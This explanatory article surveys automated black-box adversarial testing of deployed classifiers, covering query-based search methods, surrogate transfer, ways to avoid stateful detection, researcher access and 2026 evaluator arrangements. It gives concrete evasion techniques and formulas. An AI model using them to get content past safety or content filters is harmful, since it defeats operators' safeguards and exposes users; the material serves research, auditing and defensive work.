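# Automated black-box testing of deployed classifiers: queries, cost, access and human work

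## What it means to test a classifier by querying it

Automated black-box testing searches for inputs that a classifier gets wrong, without examining the classifier's internals. A program sends the classifier an input, reads the answer and uses it to choose the next input, repeating this until it finds a mistake of the right kind or its budget runs out. Possible targets include spam filters, malware detectors, the image filters on social networks and the safety filters on language models. Most of the attention has gone to images. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of work since 2014, collected 164 such methods for image classifiers alone.

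Papers call the program an attack and the person who runs it an attacker, even when that person works for the company that built the classifier. *Tester* is more neutral and covers anyone who runs such a program, with or without permission. The *operator* is whoever runs the classifier and decides what it returns and to whom.

### A picture filter and its boundary

*Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) uses a running example of a social network that passes every uploaded picture through a filter for inappropriate content. The filter is a *classifier*, a function that takes an input and returns a label, here "block" or "pass". The filter receives each picture as a list of numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack on a network that takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels.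 A picture of that size is a list of 268,203 numbers, or one point in a space of 268,203 dimensions. The filter typically turns these numbers into a score and blocks the picture when the score passes a threshold. The *decision boundary* is the set of points at which the decision changes. Training produces this boundary without anyone specifying it, and the space is far too large for anyone to inspect point by point.

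If the filter rightly blocks a picture but lets through a copy whose numbers have been changed too slightly for a person to notice, the altered copy is an *adversarial example*. For a classifier f and a picture x with correct label y, it is a picture x′ such that f(x′) ≠ y and ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. The distance ‖x′ − x‖ is the *perturbation size*, and ε is the largest size the tester allows. Two common measures are ℓ∞, the largest change to any single number, and ℓ2, the ordinary straight-line distance, which combines all the changes. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets every colour value move by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

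Distance here is an imperfect stand-in for whether the altered input still shows the same thing. Chen and colleagues call the best measure of similarity an open question. Other kinds of input need other stand-ins. For spam, one can count the words that the sender adds or removes. Malware is harder. Biggio and Roli (2017) point out in *Wild Patterns* that the altered program must still do its damage, and that a small distance doesn't guarantee this.

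If a classifier has only two labels, a test succeeds when it changes the label the classifier returns. Many classifiers have hundreds of labels. For these, an *untargeted* test succeeds if the classifier returns any wrong label, while a *targeted* test succeeds only if it returns a particular wrong label, which is harder to achieve.

### Queries, answers and iterations

A *query* is one input sent to the classifier and the answer that comes back. A tester with *black-box access* can send inputs and see outputs but can't see the model's parameters or code. White-box access lets the tester see those too. Under *label-only feedback* (also called "hard-label" or "decision-based"), the answer contains only the classifier's decision, such as whether an uploaded picture was posted or blocked. Under *score feedback*, the answer includes a confidence number for some or all labels, so the tester can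 see that a small change lowered the score from, say, 0.97 to 0.94 even though the picture is still blocked.

A *flagged query* is one that the classifier labels as bad, whether or not the label is correct. If the filter blocks a photograph of a puppy, that query counts as flagged. A successful adversarial example doesn't count, even if the picture is offensive, because the filter lets it through. The distinction matters because testers can lose their accounts for sending flagged queries.

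Some testers get no answers from the classifier. Suya and colleagues give the example of a malware author who wants to evade a victim's detector but cannot query it. Such a tester can build a *surrogate model*, a local stand-in for the classifier under test, find adversarial examples on it, and then try them on the real target, a step called *transfer*. Operators can look for signs of testing by comparing each query with earlier ones instead of judging it alone, which is called *stateful detection*.

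A query is easily confused with an *iteration*, or step, which is one round of the search in which the program improves its candidate once. An iteration may use one query or hundreds. In the label-only programs that Debenedetti and colleagues analysed, some steps check a single point with one query, while others use a series of queries to measure the distance to the boundary along some direction. Reporting steps instead of queries can therefore make an attack seem to need far fewer queries than it does. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) estimated that an attack on Google's image-labelling service that took about 170 steps had used 20,000 queries for one picture, or nearly 120 per step.

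### Fixed tests and adaptive tests

Classifiers are usually graded on a *fixed test set*, a collection of inputs with known correct answers, chosen before the test begins. For the picture filter, this might be 10,000 labelled uploads. The result is the share of bad pictures the filter blocks and the share of harmless ones it blocks by mistake. In an *adaptive test*, each new input depends on the classifier's answer to the previous one.

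A fixed test estimates how often the filter errs on pictures like those in the test set. An adaptive test starts from one bad picture and checks whether the program can find, within its budget, a similar picture that the filter misjudges. Even when mistakes are too rare to appear in any sample of practical size, every picture the filter blocks can have a very similar one that it misjudges.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*, show how much a classifier's performance on fixed test images can differ from its performance when a program searches for images it mislabels. Their classifier labelled 77.2% of its fixed test images correctly. For each of 1,000 test images, they drew a random target label and had a program search for an altered version that the classifier would give that label, with no colour value changed by more than 5% of its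 range. With up to a million queries per image, the program succeeded on 99.2% of the images. It succeeded on 99.6% with a second classifier, which had labelled 80.5% of its fixed test images correctly.

A 2005 experiment suggests that a fixed test may not even rank classifiers correctly. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek trained a naive Bayes filter, the most popular type at the time, and a maximum entropy filter on 500,000 messages from Hotmail users. Both filters give every word a weight, add up the weights and block the message if the sum is too high, but they differ in how training sets the weights. On a fixed set of 10,000 later messages, with both filters set to block 10% of legitimate mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam. Lowd and Meek then counted how many innocent-looking words a spammer must add to get half of the blocked spam through.

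| How the spammer chooses the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses from public texts, no queries | 112 words | 149 words |
| Quick search by queries | 59 words | 20 words |
| Thorough search by queries | 29 words | 9 words |

The maximum entropy spam filter is more accurate than the naive Bayes filter and harder to evade by guessing, but it is easier to evade for a spammer who can query it, because it gives a few features very large weights. Its single strongest sign of legitimate mail supplied about 63% of what a typical blocked message needed to get through, compared with 13% in the naive Bayes filter. A spammer who guesses will probably miss these few features, but a program that tries every word in a dictionary will find the ones that are words.

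Two spam filters are too few to show that accurate classifiers are always fragile. Biggio and Roli use two hypothetical classifiers to make the general point that one classifier can perform better than another without an attack but worse as the attack gets stronger. They favour plotting performance against attack strength, which shows this change when a single accuracy figure can't.

An adaptive test that succeeds shows that an adversarial example exists, but when it fails, the classifier may be robust or the search may be poor. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) describes how defensive distillation, a training method, cut the success rate of some white-box attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. Those attacks followed the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input has the most effect on the output. Distillation had shrunk the gradient, but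 the misclassified inputs were not much further away. When researchers applied the same attacks to the raw numbers from which the probabilities are computed, the success rate returned to almost 100%. A failed search is therefore evidence only about that program with that budget.

### One altered input, or an alteration that works on many

A spammer can find the word lists in the table once and add them to any message, whereas the changes in most adversarial pictures can't be reused this way. An alteration that works on many inputs is called *universal*. To measure how widely their lists worked, Lowd and Meek added up to 100 words from the better list to each spam message in their test. The amount of spam blocked fell by 87% for the naive Bayes filter and by 99.9% for the maximum entropy filter. Chen and colleagues describe earlier work on universal alterations to pictures, in which one carefully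 made pattern of changes, applied to a set of natural images, led to misclassification of all of them with high probability.

A tester who finds a universal alteration can reuse it on every later input without searching again. The operator also learns more from a list of words that gets nearly any spam past the filter than from one bad picture that slips through, which could be a fluke. But the operator can also retrain the filter against such a list. When Lowd and Meek retrained their filters with the doctored messages included, both went back to blocking about as much spam as before. They seem to have retested with lists found on the old filters. If so, the retest was again a fixed test, and it didn't show how well a fresh search would have done against the new filters.

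### From spam filters to label-only search

Biggio and Roli trace this history to spam detection in 2004. They call it a misconception that it began in 2014, where many accounts start because deep networks for image recognition turned out that year to have adversarial examples. Spam detectors were among the first uses of machine learning in computer security and so, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020), the first to come under attack.

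The 2004 work, by Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues, gave the spammer perfect knowledge of the filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, thought this unrealistic and put queries in its place: the spammer mails messages to a test account behind the filter and sees which ones arrive. They also made the goal precise. Let c(x) be 1 if the filter blocks message x and 0 if it doesn't, and let a(x) be the cost of sending x in place of the message that the spammer would like to send, for instance the number of words changed. The best the spammer can do is then

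MAC(c, a) = min a(x), taken over all x with c(x) = 0,

where MAC stands for minimal adversarial cost. The spammer has no need to map the whole boundary. One message on the right side of it, at a cost near this minimum, is enough, provided that the number of queries grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

For filters that add up word weights, where each word is simply present or absent and every change counts equally, Lowd and Meek proved that a program can always evade the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes. Working out whether a given word can ever tip the decision is harder. They proved that this problem is NP-complete, which in practice means intractable for large filters. In their simulations on the Hotmail data, the program did better than the proven bound. It came within 17% of the minimum in more than half the runs and never exceeded it by more than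 50%. These figures exclude the runs in which the program couldn't get started, which were 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy.

Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) observed that an attack of this kind fails trivially if the spammer gets no feedback, either from bounce messages or from hidden images that signal when someone opens the email.

Methods built for sums of word weights don't work on deep networks. Query-based search on deep networks grew rapidly in 2017, beginning with programs that used scores. Chen and colleagues estimated the gradient, which a white-box attacker could compute directly, by raising and lowering the values of individual pixels and comparing the scores. Ilyas and colleagues estimated it from random changes to the whole picture at once, and applied the method to Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service. They altered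 a photograph of a rifle to suppress the gun-related labels, and one of skiers until the service called it a dog. Their paper was replaced the next year by *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), which describes the work as the first targeted attack on that service. Suya, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Query-limited Black-box Attacks to Classifiers*, returned to spam and sought to minimise the number of queries, reasoning that each one requires sending an email and might spoil an account.

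All of these programs needed scores, which Brendel and colleagues argued deployed systems rarely return. Their Boundary Attack of December 2017 needed only the classifier's decision. It starts from an input that already gets the wrong label and moves it towards the original for as long as the label stays wrong. They tried it on two models sold by Clarifai, one for brand logos and one for celebrities. Clarifai returned confidence scores, but the researchers did not give them to the program. It found adversarial examples, though most pictures needed larger changes than on laboratory models, and in some the noise was slightly visible.

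These figures describe spam filters trained on mail from 2004 and image models from around 2017, so they can't be used to judge what Google or Clarifai run today. The set-up is less dated than the models, and *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) still begins with someone trying to get a picture past a filter that returns only a label.

### Who runs these tests

Criminals have the oldest reason to test a classifier, which is to evade it. Spammers were reworking their messages to get past filters before anyone published a theory of such attacks. Biggio and Roli urge designers to simulate attacks on a system and fix the weaknesses they find before putting it into service, because a designer who waits for real attacks can fix a weakness only after someone has exploited it. Public institutes that evaluate AI systems also run such tests, as do outside researchers like those who queried Google's and Clarifai's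 services.

Developers and outsiders, including attackers, can all test a classifier with the same program. Brendel and colleagues released the Boundary Attack in Foolbox, a public toolbox, and Suya and colleagues published open code with their 2023 survey. Debenedetti and colleagues note that even people with full access to a model use label-only programs when its gradient is hard to compute. Lowd and Meek conceded in 2005 that solving a spammer's problem may look counterproductive, but replied that nobody can fix weaknesses without first learning what they are. The program is still just as useful to the spammer. Testers differ in their access, since a developer can switch off the rate limits and read the logs, while an outsider has only the access the operator allows.

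## What access the tester needs

The term "black-box access" covers testers in very different positions. One tester can upload thousands of pictures to a filter, read a confidence score each time and practise on a similar filter of their own, while another gets a single attempt and has nothing to practise on. A method that suits one may be useless to the other, yet papers often compare such methods directly. Suya and colleagues therefore sorted the 164 attacks in their survey by the access each one assumes.

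### Queries, feedback and data

Some testers, like the malware author in the previous section, can't query the classifier before the final attempt. Most can, though rate limits, fees or the wish to stay unnoticed restrict how often. Testers can query without limit when the classifier runs on their own computer, even if a secure enclave, a sealed part of the processor, hides its parameters.

Answers also differ in how much they reveal. Commercial services often return *top-k scores*, the confidence numbers for the k most likely labels, which reveal more than a label alone but less than a score for every label. Google's image-labelling service chooses among tens of thousands of labels, and ordinary customers have little use for a score on every one. Clarifai's models return scores for at most 200 labels. A service with only a few labels may return all the scores.

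The tester may already have *auxiliary data*, meaning examples of the kind of input the classifier handles. Suya and colleagues grade this data by quality and quantity. Quality is whether the data overlaps with the operator's training data completely, partly or not at all. Quantity is whether there is enough of it to train a useful model. A ready-made model downloaded from the internet also counts as auxiliary data. If its makers trained it on data like the operator's, the tester benefits from that data without seeing it.

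These distinctions give 24 combinations, and Suya and colleagues found no published attack for half of them. A tester can usually collect plenty of loosely related pictures from the internet but can't sample the operator's private training data, and nobody had designed an attack for that situation, with or without queries. Only one attack was designed for top-k scores. Most work on attacks without queries assumes access to data just like the operator's, so its success rates probably overstate what an outsider could do.

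### When a score helps less than a label

Attacks that use a classifier's top score can do worse than attacks that use only its label, even though the score gives the tester more information. Suya and colleagues compared targeted attacks on an image classifier that returned one label and its score, with a limit of 100,000 queries per attack. They adapted the Square Attack, one of the best methods for testers who receive every score, to work with the top score alone. The adapted version clearly beat the only earlier method for this setting, but SignFlip, which uses only the label, mostly beat both.

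When the classifier returns only its top score, a targeted search lacks the number it most needs, the score for the target label. Suppose the tester wants the classifier to call a picture of skiers a dog. With all the scores, the program can start from the skiers and track the score for "dog" as it rises. With only the top score, the score for "dog" is hidden until "dog" is the top label, so the program has to start from a picture of a dog and move that picture towards the skiers while keeping "dog" on top. The tester wants to know how much closer to the skiers the picture can get, but the score measures the classifier's confidence in "dog", which is only loosely related. The adapted method also needed a rule for when to take the next step closer. The rule from the earlier method made it perform worse, so Suya and colleagues had to devise a new one.

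A tester can always ignore scores, so the best possible method with scores must do at least as well as the best without them. A particular method can still do worse, because it can waste queries following a score that is a poor guide to the goal. Scores help a great deal when a method can use them well. With 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time, while attacks with all the scores succeeded almost every time. Suya and colleagues also report a success rate of over 30% for their top-score method, apparently at the same query limit, so it may have done better than the best label-only attack.

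Untargeted attacks don't have this problem, because the correct label stays on top and its score stays visible until the attack succeeds. Hiding every score but the top one therefore makes targeted testing much harder but barely affects untargeted testing. Hiding the top score too would have made targeted testing only slightly harder in 2023, though someone may since have found a better way to use that score.

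### Testing without queries

A tester who can't query the classifier can still attack a surrogate, the local stand-in from the previous section, and hope that the result transfers. The usual procedure goes like this:

1. Download or train one or more surrogates that do the same job as the target.
2. Take the original picture x and compute the surrogate's gradient, which is possible because the tester has its parameters.
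3. Nudge every colour value by a small fixed amount in the direction that makes the surrogate more wrong, and pull back any value that has moved more than ε from the original.
4. Repeat, then send the result to the target.

In symbols, each round computes

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ))),

where L is the surrogate's loss, a number that grows as the surrogate's answer gets worse, and "clip" enforces the limit ε. In a targeted attack the program instead lowers the loss for the label it wants. Suya and colleagues used the common setting α = ε/T for T rounds, with 10 rounds for untargeted attacks and 40 for targeted ones. With ε at 16/255, each of the 10 rounds moves a colour value by at most 1.6 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. A tester with several surrogates can add up their losses, so that the picture has to work on all of them at once.

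These rounds use no queries, so the tester can't tell whether the altered pictures fool the target. In the 2023 experiments, the pictures fooled the surrogates almost immediately, when few of them yet fooled the target. Running one method for longer raised its success on the target from under 20% to nearly 80%. But on a target trained to resist adversarial examples, success peaked after about ten rounds, even though the surrogates' loss kept improving. Suya and colleagues found nothing in the surrogates' results that reliably showed when to stop.

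### Why the surrogate has to resemble the target

The rounds above push a picture across the surrogate's decision boundary. This helps only if the target's boundary is in roughly the same place. Models trained for the same task often have similar boundaries, but how similar they are depends on the training.

In *Hybrid Batch Attacks*, Suya, Chi and colleagues (2019) tested how the choice of surrogate affects transfer on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. They used three ordinary surrogates and two *robust* ones, trained on adversarial examples to make them harder to fool. Against a robust target, 10.1% of the adversarial pictures made on the ordinary surrogates transferred, compared with 40.7% for the robust surrogates. Against an ordinary target, the rates were 63.6% for the ordinary surrogates and 18.4% for the robust ones. The attacks on the ordinary target were targeted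 and those on the robust target weren't, so the rates are comparable only within each target. They tried all 31 combinations of the five surrogates, and none did well against both targets.

Their explanation is that robust models rely on the main features of a picture, while ordinary models also rely on faint patterns that people don't notice. Changing the faint patterns makes many ordinary models misclassify the picture but doesn't affect a robust one. If this is right, a tester who doesn't know how the operator trained the classifier can't know which surrogate to choose.

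Transfer also gets harder with more labels. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the 2019 team aimed each picture at the label that the target considered least likely. Three surrogates together achieved a transfer rate of 3.4%, and no single surrogate exceeded 0.2%. The 2023 figure of nearly 80% was also for targeted attacks on an ImageNet model. Newer methods explain some of the gap, and a slightly larger ε probably helped. The 2023 surrogates also included a smaller version of the target's own design, unlike those from 2019. When the researchers halved ε, even the newer methods could fall below 60% on untargeted attacks, which are easier. An attack's transfer rate therefore depends on the conditions of the test.

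In both sets of experiments, the surrogates had learned the same task as the target, with the same labels. Outside image recognition, a tester may have no comparable surrogate, and Suya and colleagues warn in their survey that good public models may not exist in the fields where security matters most. A tester who can query the target could instead train a surrogate on its answers, but this has worked mainly on small problems and takes many queries. One method for copying CIFAR-10 image classifiers needs at least 4 million, although the tester makes them only once and can use the copy for every later attack.

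### Using a surrogate to save queries

A tester with both a surrogate and query access can combine them. The simplest *hybrid* tries a transfer first, which takes one query, and searches with further queries only if the transfer fails. When Suya and colleagues added this step to the Square Attack in 2023, using four surrogates, the average fell from 2,317 queries per picture to 117. Both versions succeeded on every picture. A more elaborate method, which used the same surrogates to guide its search, needed 1,242 queries on average.

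Many pictures may have taken one query and a minority far more, so the average of 117 isn't necessarily typical. In the 2019 experiments, a hybrid attack on an ordinary CIFAR-10 target cut the average from 1,203 queries per adversarial example to 276. Among the pictures that didn't transfer directly, the average still fell, from 2,143 to 781, because a failed transfer was a better place to start searching than the original picture. It had presumably moved most of the way to the boundary already.

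On ImageNet, where almost nothing transferred directly, nearly all the benefit came from better starting points, which cut one method's average from 18,797 queries to 14,430. Surrogates that are bad for transfer usually give poor starting points too. On the robust CIFAR-10 target, ordinary surrogates saved only 3.8% of the queries with one search method and 0.7% with another, while robust surrogates saved 20.5% and 32.1%.

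In 2019, Suya and colleagues also hoped to use the surrogate's gradient to steer the search on the target. This failed because the two models' gradients were almost perpendicular, even though the models agreed about most pictures. All these hybrids received full scores from the target. Suya and colleagues expected better starting points to help label-only testers too, but didn't test this.

### One query per picture

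Most query-based searches send many slightly different versions of one picture, which an operator can notice. *You Only Query Once* (Willmott, Sahu and colleagues, 2021) shows that a program can succeed without ever sending the same picture twice if it looks for a universal alteration, a pattern that works on photographs in general. Changing the label of one particular photograph requires repeated queries about that photograph, but each version of a universal pattern can be tested on new ones.

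To keep the search manageable, the researchers built the pattern by repeating one small tile across the picture. The tile is 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, so the program searches for only 27 numbers. In each round it draws a set of random tiles, adds each tile to a fresh batch of pictures, and ranks the tiles by how much they confuse the classifier. It then discards the pictures and draws the next set of tiles from around the better ones. The researchers ran this on five ImageNet classifiers, using 40,000 pictures for each and allowing no colour value to change by more than 5% of its range. They tested the finished pattern on 10,000 other pictures and counted only those the classifier had labelled correctly before the pattern was added. They also built a version that queries each picture twice and uses a different search method and a larger tile.

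| Classifier | Pictures misclassified, one query each | Pictures misclassified, two queries each |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.5% | 71.5% |
| ResNet-101 | 61.0% | 64.6% |
| VGG-16 | 67.5% | 76.9% |
| DenseNet-161 | 72.4% | 64.1% |
| Inception v3 | 22.0% | 45.8% |

The title is easy to misread because the program queries each picture only once but needs tens of thousands of pictures. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the pattern worked on 15.1% of test pictures after 500 queries, 49.9% after 1,000 and 83.6% after 60,000. Even 60,000 queries may be few when divided among all the pictures the pattern will later be used on.

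Targeted patterns took far more queries. A pattern meant to make ResNet-50 label pictures as an ocarina took 40 million queries, at one query per picture, and worked on 20.6% of pictures. With two queries per picture, 4 million queries gave success rates of 44% to 52% on three target labels. (The paper's abstract gives 66% for ImageNet, but the only matching figure in its results is for MNIST.) Willmott and colleagues concede that these query counts are impractical for a real attack.

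The method avoids repeated queries, but it needs a large stock of suitable pictures. The untargeted version also needs each picture's correct label and the classifier's score for that label, so a tester who sees only the classifier's labels couldn't run it as described. The researchers showed that the method follows a rule against querying similar pictures, which an operator might or might not use, but they didn't try it against a working detector.

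### Permission to test

A tester who is technically able to query a classifier may still not be allowed to test it. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reviewed the policies of seven companies that offer generative AI. The leading companies' terms of service prohibited most independent research into sensitive flaws, including attempts to bypass safeguards. A company could close a researcher's account without explanation or appeal, or take legal action.

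Longpre and colleagues report that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended the accounts of people doing public-interest research, Midjourney most often. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised. Each time, he lost the money he had already paid, and opening a new account was hard because the company also blocked credit cards and email addresses. It is unclear how common suspensions were, because Longpre and colleagues kept most cases anonymous and drew on informal conversations with people who had chosen to do such research. They add that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. But even a few bans may deter people from this research, because many researchers need the same account for the rest of their work.

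Testers in the United States also face a legal risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who accesses a computer without authorisation or exceeds their authorisation. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets it sue someone who gets around a technical protection on copyrighted work. It is hard to say whether an adversarial query does either. The Department of Justice announced in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but a company can still sue.

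Longpre and colleagues want companies to make two promises. Under a *legal safe harbour*, a company wouldn't sue researchers who follow published rules, such as reporting a flaw promptly and keeping the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Under a *technical safe harbour*, it wouldn't suspend their accounts. As of March 2024, several companies had safe harbours, but mostly for traditional security flaws such as break-ins to other people's accounts. Meta and Anthropic also reserved the right to decide alone who was acting in good faith. OpenAI had extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal.

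Criminals might call themselves researchers to gain protection from lawsuits and account bans. Longpre and colleagues answer that people would be judged afterwards on what they did, and anyone who misused a flaw would lose protection. This works for lawsuits, because a court can review everything that happened. It works less well for account bans, because an automated search can produce hundreds of flagged queries in an afternoon, and the operator has to decide whether to cut it off before anyone knows what the tester will do with the result. Longpre and colleagues therefore suggest that universities or other trusted bodies approve researchers in advance and give them traceable keys, or at least that companies offer a proper appeal. Advance approval suits an adaptive test much better, because a ban stops the search partway and an appeal won three weeks later comes too late to save it. The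 UK AI Security Institute has run a test on accounts that were exempt from bans.

### Is black-box access enough for an audit?

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that permission to query is not enough for someone who has to judge a system as a whole. They compare it with white-box access and with what they call *outside-the-box* access, meaning documents, training data, source code and the results of the developer's own tests.

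Casper and colleagues argue that white-box access makes an audit more efficient, because the auditor doesn't have to use queries to estimate the gradient. They also argue that a black-box search that finds no failures can't rule them out without further assumptions. Studying the internals gives an auditor at least a chance of finding evidence that a kind of failure is absent, although they admit that the tools for this are immature.

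The most important argument for classifiers is that an outsider can't tell which component caused a request to fail. A deployed language model often has one filter on its input and another on its output. A filter may have stopped the request, the model may have declined it, or the website may have cut the answer off. Longpre and colleagues report the same difficulty in their own work. A black-box tester may therefore spend a whole budget trying to test the filter and learn mostly about the model behind it.

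*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any informative audit and lists several advantages: queries are easy to repeat, work on any kind of model, show how the system actually behaves rather than how its documents describe it, and carry fewer risks than deeper access. The paper leaves open when an audit needs more than black-box access.

The risk that developers mention most is a leak. A leaked model would reveal trade secrets and, worse for a classifier, give attackers an exact copy on which they could search indefinitely for inputs that fool it, without querying the deployed system. Casper and colleagues think that developers can contain this risk. Auditors could use an interface that computes gradients without letting anyone copy the parameters, develop tests on a mock model and submit them to run on the real one, or work in a secure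 room at the developer's offices, as international inspectors do at nuclear plants. Financial auditors already handle secrets under contracts and professional rules. The gradient interface is the least settled of these safeguards, because the right combination of harmless-looking numbers might let someone reconstruct the model.

The access a tester needs depends on the question. A black-box test is enough for an operator who wants to know whether a stranger with an ordinary account can get a picture past the filter, and a flaw that only a white-box search can find may never matter in practice. An auditor who has to say whether the filter is sound needs more than black-box access.

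### What developers grant outside evaluators

In early 2024, according to Casper and colleagues, outside auditors of leading AI systems were known to have had black-box access and limited documentation. Some developers offered much more access in the autumn of 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI systems acted in ways their developers hadn't intended. In September Anthropic pledged to host *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. At the end of the month OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the accord is voluntary and includes a promise to work with an independent auditor or evaluator.

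Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun to receive access to the company's internal systems under its first arrangement of this kind. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Because the architecture is excluded, the arrangement probably falls short of white-box access as Casper and colleagues define it, though it goes far beyond queries.

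Publication was harder to agree on. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Under the terms announced in October, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can demand narrow redactions, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators study a narrow question and need approval to publish.

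The companies also choose their evaluators. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay it directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues made a similar complaint about researcher access programmes, where good connections to the company seemed to help.

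OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. OpenAI described the arrangement as a first phase and said it met the company's commitments under the White House accord, which called for less.

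## How the program searches

A tester who can send queries still has to decide which ones to send. Published search programs differ in their details, but nearly all of them run some version of this loop:

1. Start from a candidate picture.
2. Probe the classifier with altered versions of the candidate.
3. Estimate from the answers which change would help most.
4. Move the candidate that way.
5. Check the result with another query, and shorten or undo the move if it didn't help.
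6. Repeat until the candidate gets the wrong label within the allowed perturbation size, or until the budget runs out.

When the classifier returns confidence scores, the program can start from the original picture and make changes that lower the classifier's confidence in the original label. A classifier that returns only labels gives the same output until the picture crosses the decision boundary, so the program has to start from a picture that is already misclassified and move it back towards the original.

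### Searching with scores

Let F(x) be the score that the classifier gives to the correct label of picture x. An untargeted search has to lower this score. The gradient of F shows how, because it lists how fast the score changes as each colour value changes. A black-box tester can't compute the gradient but can estimate it by *finite differences*, as ZOO did in 2017, raising and lowering one colour value at a time:

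slope for value i ≈ (F(x + heᵢ) − F(x − heᵢ)) / 2h

Here eᵢ is a change of 1 in value i alone, and h is a small number. Each slope takes two queries, so one full gradient for the 268,203 colour values of a 299-by-299 picture would take 536,406 queries, and the program would have to estimate it again after each move. ZOO adjusted individual values instead of estimating the whole gradient before each move.

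*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* changes all the values at once, with a method called natural evolution strategies, or NES. The program draws a random pattern u, which has one random number for each colour value. It queries the picture with a small dose of the pattern added, then with the same dose subtracted. The difference between the two scores gives the slope along that pattern. After n patterns, the program combines them:

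g = (1/2nσ) · Σ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] · uᵢ

where σ sets the dose. A pattern that raises the score strongly gets a large positive weight, one that lowers it gets a negative weight, and one that makes no difference drops out. On average, the sum points roughly along the gradient. It takes 2n queries however large the picture is, although a few dozen patterns give only a rough estimate in a space of 268,203 dimensions.

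The program then moves every colour value one small step η in the direction that lowers the score:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ − η · sign(g))

This move is nearly the same as in an attack on a surrogate, but it uses the estimate g instead of the surrogate's gradient. In a targeted test, F is the score of the target label, and the program adds the step instead of subtracting it. With L queries in total and N per estimate, the program can make L/N moves, so using more queries to improve each estimate leaves fewer moves.

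The Square Attack does without a gradient. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, use *random search*, which makes a random change and keeps it if it helps. The number that the program tries to lower is the correct label's lead over its nearest rival, which *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2024) writes as

L(x′) = F_y(x′) − max F_k(x′), taken over all labels k other than y.

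The lead is positive while the correct label y has the highest score and negative when another label scores higher. In each iteration, the program picks a square patch at a random position, changes the colours inside it, and sends one query. It keeps the change if the lead has shrunk and discards it otherwise. The squares get smaller on a fixed schedule, according to *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022), and each change uses the largest perturbation the tester allows. Squares suit the many image classifiers that process a picture in small patches.

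The Square Attack doesn't follow a gradient, so misleading gradients don't affect it. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that it sometimes beat white-box attacks on standard benchmarks, even though those attacks had access to the model's parameters.

### Two operations that need only a label

Finite differences fail when the classifier returns only a label, because a small change to the input almost always leaves the label the same, giving a difference of zero. One way around this is to build a score from labels. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* describes a method that sends many noisy copies of a candidate input and counts how often the classifier returns the target label. A candidate well inside the target region keeps that label more often than one near the edge, so the program can use the count as a score. However, each count takes many queries, and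 a gradient estimate takes many counts.

Most label-only programs work at the boundary instead. They need a starting picture that already gets the wrong label, however different it is from the original. In an untargeted test, random noise is often enough. The Boundary Attack draws every colour value at random and tries again if the classifier returns the correct label. In a targeted test, the program starts from any picture that has the target label.

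To illustrate the two basic operations, suppose a picture consists of two numbers, a and b, and the filter passes it when b is at least 3. The tester has a picture at (0, 0), which the filter blocks, and a harmless one at (8, 6), which it passes. The closest passing point to (0, 0) is (0, 3), at a distance of 3, but the tester doesn't know this.

*Bisection* measures the distance to the boundary along a line. The program queries the point halfway between the two pictures, (4, 3), which passes. The boundary therefore lies between (0, 0) and (4, 3), so the program next queries (2, 1.5), which the filter blocks. Each query halves the remaining stretch, so after eight queries it is 1/256 of its original length. The program keeps the end that passes, (4, 3), which is at a distance of 5 from the original picture.

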